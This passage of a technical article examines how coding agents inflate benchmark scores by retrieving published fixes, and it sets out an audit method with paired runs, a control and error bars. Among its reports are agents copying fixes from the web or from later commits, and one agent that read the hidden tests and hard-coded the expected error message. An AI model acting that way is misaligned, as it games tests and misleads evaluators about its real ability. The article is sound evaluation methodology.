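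Cursor's study, in which the vendor measured its own product and its competitors', reports much larger effects. Jain first had an automated auditor review 731 runs of Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro, one for each public task. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the tests passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. Across all 731 runs, the agent found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the project's later history in 9%.

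Jain then closed both routes by replacing the project's history with a single commit and blocking the network, except for approved sites that supply software packages. The table compares this stricter setup with the standard one, using the highest reasoning setting tested for each model that has such settings.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard (%) | History removed, network restricted (%) | Loss (points) |
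|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.7 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 4.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |
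| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 also lost less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting that Jain lists.

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, but that doesn't mean it owed all of them to retrieval. It solved 87.1% of the tasks, so successes with retrieval made up about 55% of all tasks. Sealing the environment lowered its score by 14.1 points, about a quarter of that 55%. If nothing else changed between the runs, the model could have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. In the formula h(c − b), h was very large, but b was large too.

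The study's title overstates its results somewhat. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 outscored Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard setup and by 6.0 points in the sealed setup, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared.

Cursor has an interest in the conclusion, because Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and names the company's own CursorBench as an example. But Jain also reports that Cursor's model had the largest loss on SWE-Bench Pro and that its standard score there isn't reliable, which makes it less likely that the study was slanted in the company's favor.

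### What else changes between the two runs

Jain's sealed runs block access to the fix, but they also keep the agent from reading a library's manual or looking up an error message, as a programmer would. Some of the 14.1-point difference may come from losing that help. Jain fairly describes the difference as a proxy for the combined effect of closing both routes. The tests by Zheng and Gupta don't have this problem, because the network was off before and after.

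Cursor's images predated SWE-bench's repair, so its standard scores include a history leak that newer images might not have. The web was the more common route in the audit, though, so newer images alone would probably not have removed most of the exposure. An image can also contain software newer than the bug. In one task from 2019, an agent tried to reproduce a fault in jq, a tool for processing data, but couldn't because the installed copy already had the fix. The agent concluded that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

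Jain found that agents tried to retrieve the fix more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Differences in prompts may therefore help explain why two studies disagree about Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. The model lost 6.9 points in Gupta's test, which removed only the later history, but less than 1 point in Cursor's stricter test, which removed the history and restricted the network. The two teams used different agent software and prompts, and neither paper explains the disagreement. A model's loss in one test therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of that model.

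The automated auditor is the weakest part of Cursor's evidence, because Jain doesn't report how often it was right. Some bugs have only one sensible fix, and an agent that opens the pull request to check finished work leaves a trajectory much like that of an agent that copies. The sealed scores don't depend on the auditor and show that access to the fix mattered, but they can't confirm the 63%. Having people label a sample of the trajectories would show how accurate the auditor is.

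### Agents that didn't look up the fix

Agents that can reach the published fix don't necessarily look it up. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied whether instruction files written for agents help them solve tasks. The agents had web access, but the researchers checked by hand for cases where they had looked up the official fix and found none. Less than 1% of the agents' actions involved the web.

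Their tasks were 300 Python issues from SWE-bench Lite and 138 newer ones from lesser-known projects. For the newer tasks, they removed the Git history and had a language model rewrite the descriptions, which may also have made the original pull request harder to find by searching for its wording.

The result is reassuring about the four models tested: Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. It also agrees with Gupta's test, in which Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 lost almost nothing. But Gloaguen and colleagues don't say how many of the main experiment's roughly 4,000 runs they read. Even a small share of actions can also include many searches. Sonnet 4.5 took about 54 steps per SWE-bench Lite task, so if 1% of those steps were web requests, it would make about one request for every two tasks, and one can be enough to find a fix.

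Newer Claude models seem to search more. At the highest reasoning setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, the loss in Cursor's test rose from 0.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. The GPT models don't follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4. The loss also depends on the amount of reasoning. Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 to 5.2 points at its three lower settings and more than 8 at its two highest.

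High scores from later models need the same check. Gupta and colleagues report 79.53% for Opus 5.0 and 79.12% for Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, both from the public containers. They switched the network off, so the models couldn't have found the fixes on the web, but they could have found them in the repository's later history. Gupta and colleagues don't report scores with that history removed.

### Three levels of search-time contamination

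In their study of medical research agents, Wang and colleagues call this kind of leak search-time contamination. They divide it into three levels: benchmark metadata leakage, where search results point to the benchmark; question-context leakage, where a page contains the question or its source but not the answer; and explicit answer leakage, where a page contains both the question and the answer.

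The test for metadata leakage matches web addresses against a list of patterns. The test for question-context leakage divides the length of the longest passage that a page shares with the question by the length of the question. A language model then judges whether the page gives the answer. On one benchmark where people had independently labelled the cases, the model found 83.3% of the real answer leaks with no false alarms. There were only about a dozen such leaks, so these results are rough.

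The levels have very different effects. On MedMCQA, the share of correct predictions rose from 19% to 79% in the turn after the agent saw an explicit answer. It rose from 14% to 26% after question-context leakage and fell from 28% to 17% after metadata leakage. (A turn with no prediction counted as wrong, which lowers all of these figures.) Counting every visit to a suspicious site as cheating would therefore exaggerate the problem. But question-context leakage is a useful warning, because on most of the benchmarks, agents that had found the question were more likely to find the answer later.

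Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation at 4 points, on 149 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure appears to be the agent's score on all the questions minus its score on those with no metadata leakage, so it compares two different sets of questions. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149. Even if it would have missed all three without the leak, they would add only 2 points to its score.

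An agent can find many of the test answers without raising its score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 medical questions, but it scored 99% with search on and 97% with search off. Like Opus 4.8 on many of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, it could usually succeed without the answers it found.

The three levels also apply to coding. A copy of the benchmark's dataset in the search results is metadata leakage, and the merged fix is an explicit answer. Jain's auditor also found an agent that had opened a copy of SWE-bench with the hidden tests and official fix on the page. The original bug report would count as question context, but programmers are supposed to read it, and it may include a screenshot or a discussion that the task description only links to. The same page may also link to the fix, so an agent reading the report legitimately can reach an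 explicit answer by following one link.

### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ in which route they close and in how much ordinary work they prevent.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing later history | Fixes stored in the container | Fixes on the web | Some preparation of each image |
| Removing all history | Fixes stored in the container | Fixes on the web | The record of why earlier code was written |
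| Blocking the network | Published fixes and copies of the benchmark | Fixes stored in the container | Documentation, packages and linked bug reports |
| Checking trajectories | Any route the checker recognises | Routes it doesn't recognise, and use it can't tell from honest work | Reading time or model fees, and some false accusations |

Removing the later history is the easiest to justify because the test stays realistic without it. No developer working at the base commit could have read those commits. Gupta and colleagues kept the earlier history, which a developer would have had. Cursor's setup removes the earlier history too while the agent works, then restores it for scoring. This is easier to implement correctly because it doesn't have to separate allowed commits from forbidden ones, but it deprives the agent of a normal source of information about the code.

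Blocking the network can cut the agent off from information it needs for a task. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), the CodeArts Model Team turned off web retrieval for its tests, acknowledging that some task descriptions rely on links and images that the agent could then no longer open. It judged the risk of a leak to be worse. Cursor lets the agent install packages but blocks all other network access, which Jain describes as a best-effort control. A rule in the prompt is simpler to set up than either, but it works only if the model obeys. Zheng and colleagues forbid network access in the prompt and also block it.

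Checking trajectories is the only one of these remedies that an evaluator can apply to finished runs, provided someone saved the trajectories. It can also reveal problems that nobody thought to block. In Cursor's audit, one agent had obtained the hidden tests and written the exact error message the tests checked for into its code.

The CodeArts team also uses trajectories to enforce a ban on inspecting the project's history. Where the agent software can't block inspection, the team searches the trajectory afterwards and marks an otherwise successful run as failed if the agent looked at the history. The rule is easy to apply but stricter than necessary, because it also fails an agent that read only the earlier history, found the cause of the bug and wrote its own fix. If the later commits were removed from the container beforehand, that agent's run could still count as a success.

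These measures don't affect what a model learned in training, so a score may be contaminated even when the agent can't reach the published fix. Benchmarks built from private code reduce both risks and let agents use the web and the project's history as they would at work. However, outsiders can't inspect the tasks or repeat the test.

Open access is also the right choice for some evaluations. If a company's software depends on a library with a known bug, an agent's best option may be to find and apply the library's official fix. A benchmark could measure how reliably agents do that, and the published fix would then belong in the retrieval database. SWE-Bench Pro scores obtained with open network access mix this skill with the ability to repair a bug that nobody has fixed yet, but most readers take the scores to measure the second ability.

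## How to audit a retrieval benchmark and report the result

An agent's score on SWE-Bench Pro can reflect both its ability to repair a bug and its ability to find someone else's repair. An evaluator can separate the two by running the same problems several times and changing only what the agent can retrieve. This works for any retrieval store whose contents the evaluator controls.

### Four conditions and a control

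Here is an invented audit of a system that puts the five highest-ranked documents in its prompt. The benchmark has 164 problems, like HumanEval.

| Run | What the model receives with the problem | Solved | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Nothing | 82 | 50.0 |
| Target-absent | The top five documents after removing the target and its near-duplicates | 94 | 57.3 |
| Control | The same, after also removing the document that took the target's place | 91 | 55.5 |
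| Target-present | The top five documents from the full store | 142 | 86.6 |
| Target handed over | The target alone | 151 | 92.1 |

Retrieval seems to add 60 problems (142 − 82), or 36.6 points. Removing the targets eliminates 48 of the 60, so the inflation is 29.3 points. The other 12, or 7.3 points, come from code that isn't the answer. The model solves 9 more problems when it gets the target directly than in the target-present run, which suggests that the retriever sometimes missed the target or that the other documents lowered the model's accuracy.

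Everything except the documents has to stay the same across runs, including the model version, the instructions and the limit on prompt length. In CodeRAG-Bench, StarCoder2-7B gained at least 40 points on MBPP from documents that didn't contain the answer, probably because the prompt without retrieval had no examples of what an answer looks like. Putting the same one or two worked examples in every prompt would largely prevent this.

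The evaluator should also save the final prompts, because only they show how often the target reached the model.

If the system is an agent, the evaluator has to remove the target from everything the agent can open, not only from the first list of results. Nobody can do that to the live web, so the evaluator has to either give the agent a frozen copy of some pages or block its network access during the run.

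### Filling the gap

The target-absent prompt should replace the target with the next document in the ranking, because a search of a store without the target would return that document. If the evaluator only deletes the target, the model receives four documents instead of five. Its score may change because the prompt is shorter or has one fewer worked example, regardless of what the target contained.

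The easiest way to exclude the test answer is to retrieve perhaps 50 documents for each problem, remove the target and its near-duplicates, and keep the first five that remain. Shao and colleagues filtered their search results in much the same way to avoid rebuilding an index. The results can differ slightly from those of a rebuilt index, because BM25 calculates how rare a word is from every document in the store, including the ones filtered out.

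The evaluator also has to decide whether to exclude only the current problem's target or the targets of all 164 problems. This choice may affect the scores, because solutions to the other problems can serve as worked examples. Either option is defensible if the evaluator states it. Parvez and colleagues don't say which they chose, which makes REDCODER's target-absent scores harder to interpret.

Removing any highly ranked document might lower the score a little, so the control measures that effect. It starts from the target-absent results and removes the document that moved into the target's place. If the target ranked third, the control removes the new third document and the next one moves up. Neither run contains the target, so the difference between their scores is the effect of losing an ordinary document at that rank. In the invented audit, this removal reduces the number of problems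 solved by 3, compared with 48 for removing the target.

If the model had solved 30 fewer problems in the control, the evaluator should read the documents that the control removed. Many of them would probably contain the solution in another form that the duplicate search missed.

### Comparing each problem with itself

The problems on which the system retrieved the target can differ in difficulty from those on which it didn't. Comparing the two groups is therefore misleading, even when only a target-present run is available.

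Suppose the retriever finds the target for 100 of the 164 problems, mostly familiar exercises with clear descriptions. The model solves 95 of these with the target and would have solved 80 without it. It solves 24 of the remaining 64. The model scores 95% on problems where the target was retrieved and 37.5% on the rest, a gap of 57.5 points, but the targets added only 15 correct solutions, or 9.1 points on the whole benchmark.

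The error can also go the other way. In their study of medical research agents, Wang and colleagues compared groups of questions like this and stated that they assume the groups are equally difficult. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the agent scored 88.03% when its search results included benchmark-related pages and 92.78% when they didn't. It scored 68.75% on the 16 questions where it also found the question's text but not the answer. Finding a question's text is unlikely to make an agent worse at answering it. More likely, the agent searched longer on questions it found hard and so found more of these pages.

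Running each problem with and without the target avoids this, because each problem is compared with itself. The evaluator can then also report the change on only the problems where the target reached the prompt, as long as both scores cover the same problems.

### Calculating the uncertainty

Let b be the number of problems the system solves only when the target is present, c the number it solves only when the target is absent, and n the total. (These are counts, not the success rates b and c in the formula h(c − b).) Then:

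inflation = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The two runs' scores on each problem differ by 1, −1 or 0. The average of these differences is (b − c)/n, and the average of their squares is (b + c)/n. The variance is the second average minus the square of the first. Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error.

In the invented audit, the system solved 90 problems in both runs, 52 only with the target, 4 only without it, and 18 in neither. So n = 164, b = 52 and c = 4:

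inflation = 48 / 164 = 0.293

standard error = √(56 − 48²/164) / 164 = 0.0395

95% interval = 0.293 ± 1.96 × 0.0395

The inflation is 29.3 points, with a 95% interval of about 21.5 to 37.0. The formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) divides by n − 1 to calculate the variance, which gives the same interval to one decimal place.

Treating the two runs as if they used different problems would give a standard error of 4.7 points instead of 3.9. The paired calculation is more precise because a problem that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that the difference between two typical models on HumanEval must be about 11 points to be statistically significant with the unpaired method, 8 with the paired method, and 2 to 4 if the evaluator also averages many attempts per problem.

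The interval is less reliable when b and c are small. Suppose they are 9 and 2. The McNemar test measures how surprising such an uneven split would be if a problem were equally likely to change in either direction. Its exact version gives p = 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05, while the less conservative mid-p version gives 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version or the standard large-sample test over the exact one. An evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results.

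Some problems will change from solved to unsolved even if nothing in the store changes, because models don't give the same answer every time. Running the target-absent condition twice shows how many. Averaging several attempts per problem reduces this noise. In Miller's calculation, which assumes the chance of solving a problem is spread evenly from zero to one, two attempts cut the variance of a single score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds in this case, because the choice of problems also adds variance. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its answers are, because that can change the score itself. With averaged attempts, each problem has a fractional score, so the evaluator has to replace the formula for b and c with the ordinary standard error of the 164 differences.

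Problems from the same software project share a retrieval store, a coding style and often the same helper functions, so 300 problems from ten projects carry less information than 300 unrelated ones. Miller gives a clustered standard error for such cases. On one reading test with several questions per passage, it was three times the ordinary standard error. RepoEval's 373 functions come from only six repositories, which is too few for even the clustered standard error to be reliable.

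### Checking for copying

The paired runs show that the target raised the score. Comparing each output with the documents in its prompt helps show whether the model copied the target.

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on a set of coding-agent tasks. They compared each successful solution with the reference solution on two measures, the Jaccard similarity of the added lines and a score for how much text the two share in the same order. On refactoring tasks, where an agent reorganises code without changing what it does, Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51 and 0.68 on these measures and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.35 and 0.61. The researchers conclude that the models were not reproducing memorised solutions, because that would have produced scores clustered near 1. But they report only averages, and an average of 0.51 could also come from a mixture of near-copies and unrelated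 solutions.

They also searched the agents' logs, because the agents had internet access, and found attempts to fetch code from GitHub in 4 of 210 runs. All 4 runs still failed the task.

A retrieval audit can improve on this check in two ways. It should compare the output with every retrieved document, since the model may have copied a near-duplicate instead of the target. It should also use the target-absent outputs as a baseline. If these have an average similarity of 0.45 to targets the model never saw, then 0.45 is the similarity to expect from independent work on this benchmark. An average of 0.95 in the target-present run would then be strong evidence of copying.

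The evaluator should replace all names with placeholders before comparing lines. Otherwise the renamed copy of `sum_even`, for example, would share no complete line with the original.

An auditor can also mark the stored target, for example by renaming the variable `total` to `total_q7`. If `total_q7` appears in the output, the model took it from the store. Zhu and colleagues' stored solutions with deliberate errors could reveal copying in the same way, but an unusual name doesn't break the program.

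A model can also use the method in a retrieved solution without copying its code. The copying check would miss this, even though the model got the answer from the target. A large difference between the runs therefore still matters when similarity is low.

### Accuracy without context and the gain from gold context

Some benchmark designers check for leakage before they test any retrieval system. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, published in May 2026, introduces SeedRG, a method for question-answering benchmarks, and two measures of a benchmark's quality. A good benchmark should have low "leakage error" (the model's accuracy without any context) and high "answerability accuracy" (the increase in accuracy when the model gets the gold context).

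SeedRG takes an existing question and its supporting passage, maps the chain of facts that leads to the answer, and replaces the names with new ones of the same type. For example, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about the lead singer of "Mellow Vibes Harmony". SeedRG then has a model answer the new question three times without the passage, and discards the question if any answer is correct.

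On questions derived from HotpotQA, SeedRG reduced GPT-5's accuracy without context from 50.0% to 1.4% and raised the gain from gold context from 33.8 to 41.8 points. The paper states that SeedRG's gains are consistently the largest, but its table has exceptions. For example, GPT-5 gained 50.0 points on the same benchmark when a model was simply asked to write new questions.

The two measures correspond to the score without retrieval and the change in score when the model is given the gold document. They help show whether a model already knows the answers, but they can't detect a retrieval store that contains them. By these measures, HumanEval in CodeRAG-Bench would look like a fairly good retrieval benchmark, because StarCoder2-7B gained 62.8 points from gold documents that were the solutions themselves.

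A question-answering system is supposed to find the answer in a passage, so the passage has to contain it. But on a code-writing benchmark, the model is supposed to write the code itself, so a large gain from gold context is a good sign only if that context, like most library manual pages, doesn't contain the solution.

### Tasks newer than the store

Benchmark designers can prevent much of the problem by choosing tasks created after the retrieval store was collected. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) applied the same idea to training data, using test problems published after 21 September 2021 and only training data that was online before then.

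*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) continually collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records each contest's date. An evaluator can then restrict scoring to problems released after a model's training cutoff, or after the model's own release if the developer doesn't publish a cutoff. In the paper, which covered 511 problems, DeepSeek's score fell sharply on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, and GPT-4o's fell on those released after October 2023, around its training cutoff.

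A fall in scores after the cutoff isn't proof of leakage, because later contests may be harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) controls for this by comparing each model with others whose cutoffs lie outside the period. It also repeats the calculation at dates when nothing about the model changed. For one DeepSeek model, the apparent effect was 5.1 points at the real cutoff but 7.9 and 10.3 points at two earlier dates, so the paper doesn't claim to have found leakage in that model.

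A benchmark can also run out of problems newer than a model's training data. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, still uses a LiveCodeBench release of 1,055 problems, the latest from April 2025. If a model's training data extends past that month, the release contains no problems newer than the data.

A task used to test a retrieval system has to be newer than both the model's training data and the retrieval store's snapshot. Suppose a model's training data ends in January, a contest takes place in March, and someone builds the store in June. A problem from that contest is new to the model, but the store may contain dozens of published solutions to it, which a check of the training cutoff alone would miss.

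A live store such as the web has no fixed snapshot, so a problem is protected only until someone posts a solution. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) collects problems during contests, before solutions are online, so that even a model with web search can't look them up. This works only if the model attempts the problems at that time. Repeating the test with web search a month later makes it a different and easier test, because solutions may have been posted by then.

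A search engine's date filter doesn't reliably keep test answers out of the results. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested date filters on forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Google's filter returned pages that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%. Some pages had an old date but newer content, and others displayed links to recent articles. The paper didn't test code, but repository pages and forum threads also change after they are first published, so a frozen copy of the pages is safer.

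Rewriting old problems is another way to refresh a benchmark. *Beyond Retrieval* changes the names, story and examples in LiveCodeBench problems but keeps the underlying task, which makes memorised wording less useful. However, *Beyond Retrieval* also checked that solutions to the original problems still pass the rewritten tests, so a retrieval database with those solutions still contains working answers.

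### Private code and exclusion lists

Private repositories keep solutions off the public web, but a coding assistant can still retrieve those solutions if its database indexes the repositories. This can happen when a company tests its assistant on the company's own past work and the assistant can search the finished code. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) makes a related point about training. It distinguishes five kinds of contamination by which precautions fail to stop them, and argues that a private test set stops only the simplest kind, where the test items themselves enter the training data.

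Taking problems from obscure sources can reduce the risk of contamination but may not eliminate it. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) uses 83 problems from university and regional contests that the major programming sites don't host. It claims only a lower risk, because some of the problem statements may still be public.

A benchmark's designers can also publish a list of documents that evaluators should remove from any retrieval database. A list of web addresses goes out of date quickly. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) tested the list that came with MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and found that it would have prevented only 1.5% of the contaminated cases the researchers detected, because links had expired and the content had spread to other sites. A list for a code benchmark should therefore also include fingerprints of the solutions,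 with names replaced by placeholders, so that evaluators can recognise a copy at any address.

### The case for leaving the targets in

A serious argument against removing targets at all is that real requests often do have their answers in the store, because programmers constantly reuse code and public code contains many duplicates. An evaluator who deletes every answer is therefore testing the system with an unusually unhelpful store. Stricter deletion makes this worse because it also removes documents similar to the target, which are often the most useful ones.

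Finding the right code is also hard. In *Beyond Retrieval*, the best of 11 retrievers scored 0.443 out of 1 on NDCG@10 when matching problem descriptions to solutions. With short keyword queries, the kind developers type, every retriever scored close to zero. A system that succeeds at this has done something valuable, so it seems unfair to subtract its success as "inflation".

This argument is mostly correct, but it concerns which ability to measure. Angulo and colleagues count earlier access to an answer as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the ability claimed for it. A score obtained with the answer in the database is a valid measure of finding and reusing code. It becomes misleading when a developer presents it as evidence that the system can write code nobody has written yet.

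Even as a measure of reuse, a target-present score can be too generous. In the CodeRAG-Bench store, every HumanEval problem has its solution, and few real projects already contain the answer to every request. If a share q of a team's requests have their answer in the store, a rough estimate of the system's success rate is

q × target-present score + (1 − q) × target-absent score

A buyer needs both scores to estimate how well the system will do on their own requests. With the invented scores of 86.6% and 57.3%, a team that finds existing answers for 10% of its requests should expect about 60%, and a team that finds them for 30% should expect about 66%. These estimates assume that the team's requests resemble the benchmark's problems.

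A fair test of reuse also needs requests with no answer in the database, like the 82 samples in Agent Retrieval Bench that have no correct file. Without them, a system that always pastes in its top result loses no points for copying when it should have written something new.

### What to report

Few published evaluations give enough detail to judge any of this. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. In 21 of these documents, the system could have acquired answers during the test, and only one of the 21 fully described the precautions against it. The exact rate is uncertain because the coders often disagreed about whether this kind of contamination applied to a document. Even a lenient count that includes passing mentions reaches only 38%.

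In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. The second score needs some caution, because the cleaner part may also be easier or harder than the rest. Ganhotra would also apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks, whose results outsiders currently can't check.

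For a system that retrieves code, a report should state:

- whether the score is meant to measure writing new code, finding existing code, or both
- what the store contains, when someone collected it, and whether it can change during the test
- the model's training cutoff and the dates of the tasks
- how the evaluator identified targets and near-duplicates, which documents were removed, and whether the removal covered one problem's target at a time or all of them
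- the scores in all four conditions and the control, on the same problems
- the inflation with its 95% interval, the counts b and c, and the number of attempts per problem
- how often the target reached the prompt, and how closely the outputs match the retrieved documents
- for an agent, whether it could reach later repository history or the network, and what enforced the restriction

Angulo and colleagues don't accept an instruction in the prompt as enforcement, because it works only if the system under test follows it. They also recommend allowing "unknown" as an answer, with a reason: nobody could know, nobody checked, or the developer won't say. "Unknown" is a weak answer for the contents of the retrieval store, because the evaluator can nearly always find out.

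If the claim is about writing code, the main result should be the target-absent score, which is measured without the test solutions in the retrieval database. For the invented system, an accurate summary would be: "The system solved 57.3% of the problems when their solutions were not in its database, compared with 50.0% without retrieval. With the solutions in the database, it solved 86.6%."

The evaluator should also publish the result and the retrieved documents for every problem. If someone later finds another copy of a solution in the store, they can see which problems it affected and rerun only those.
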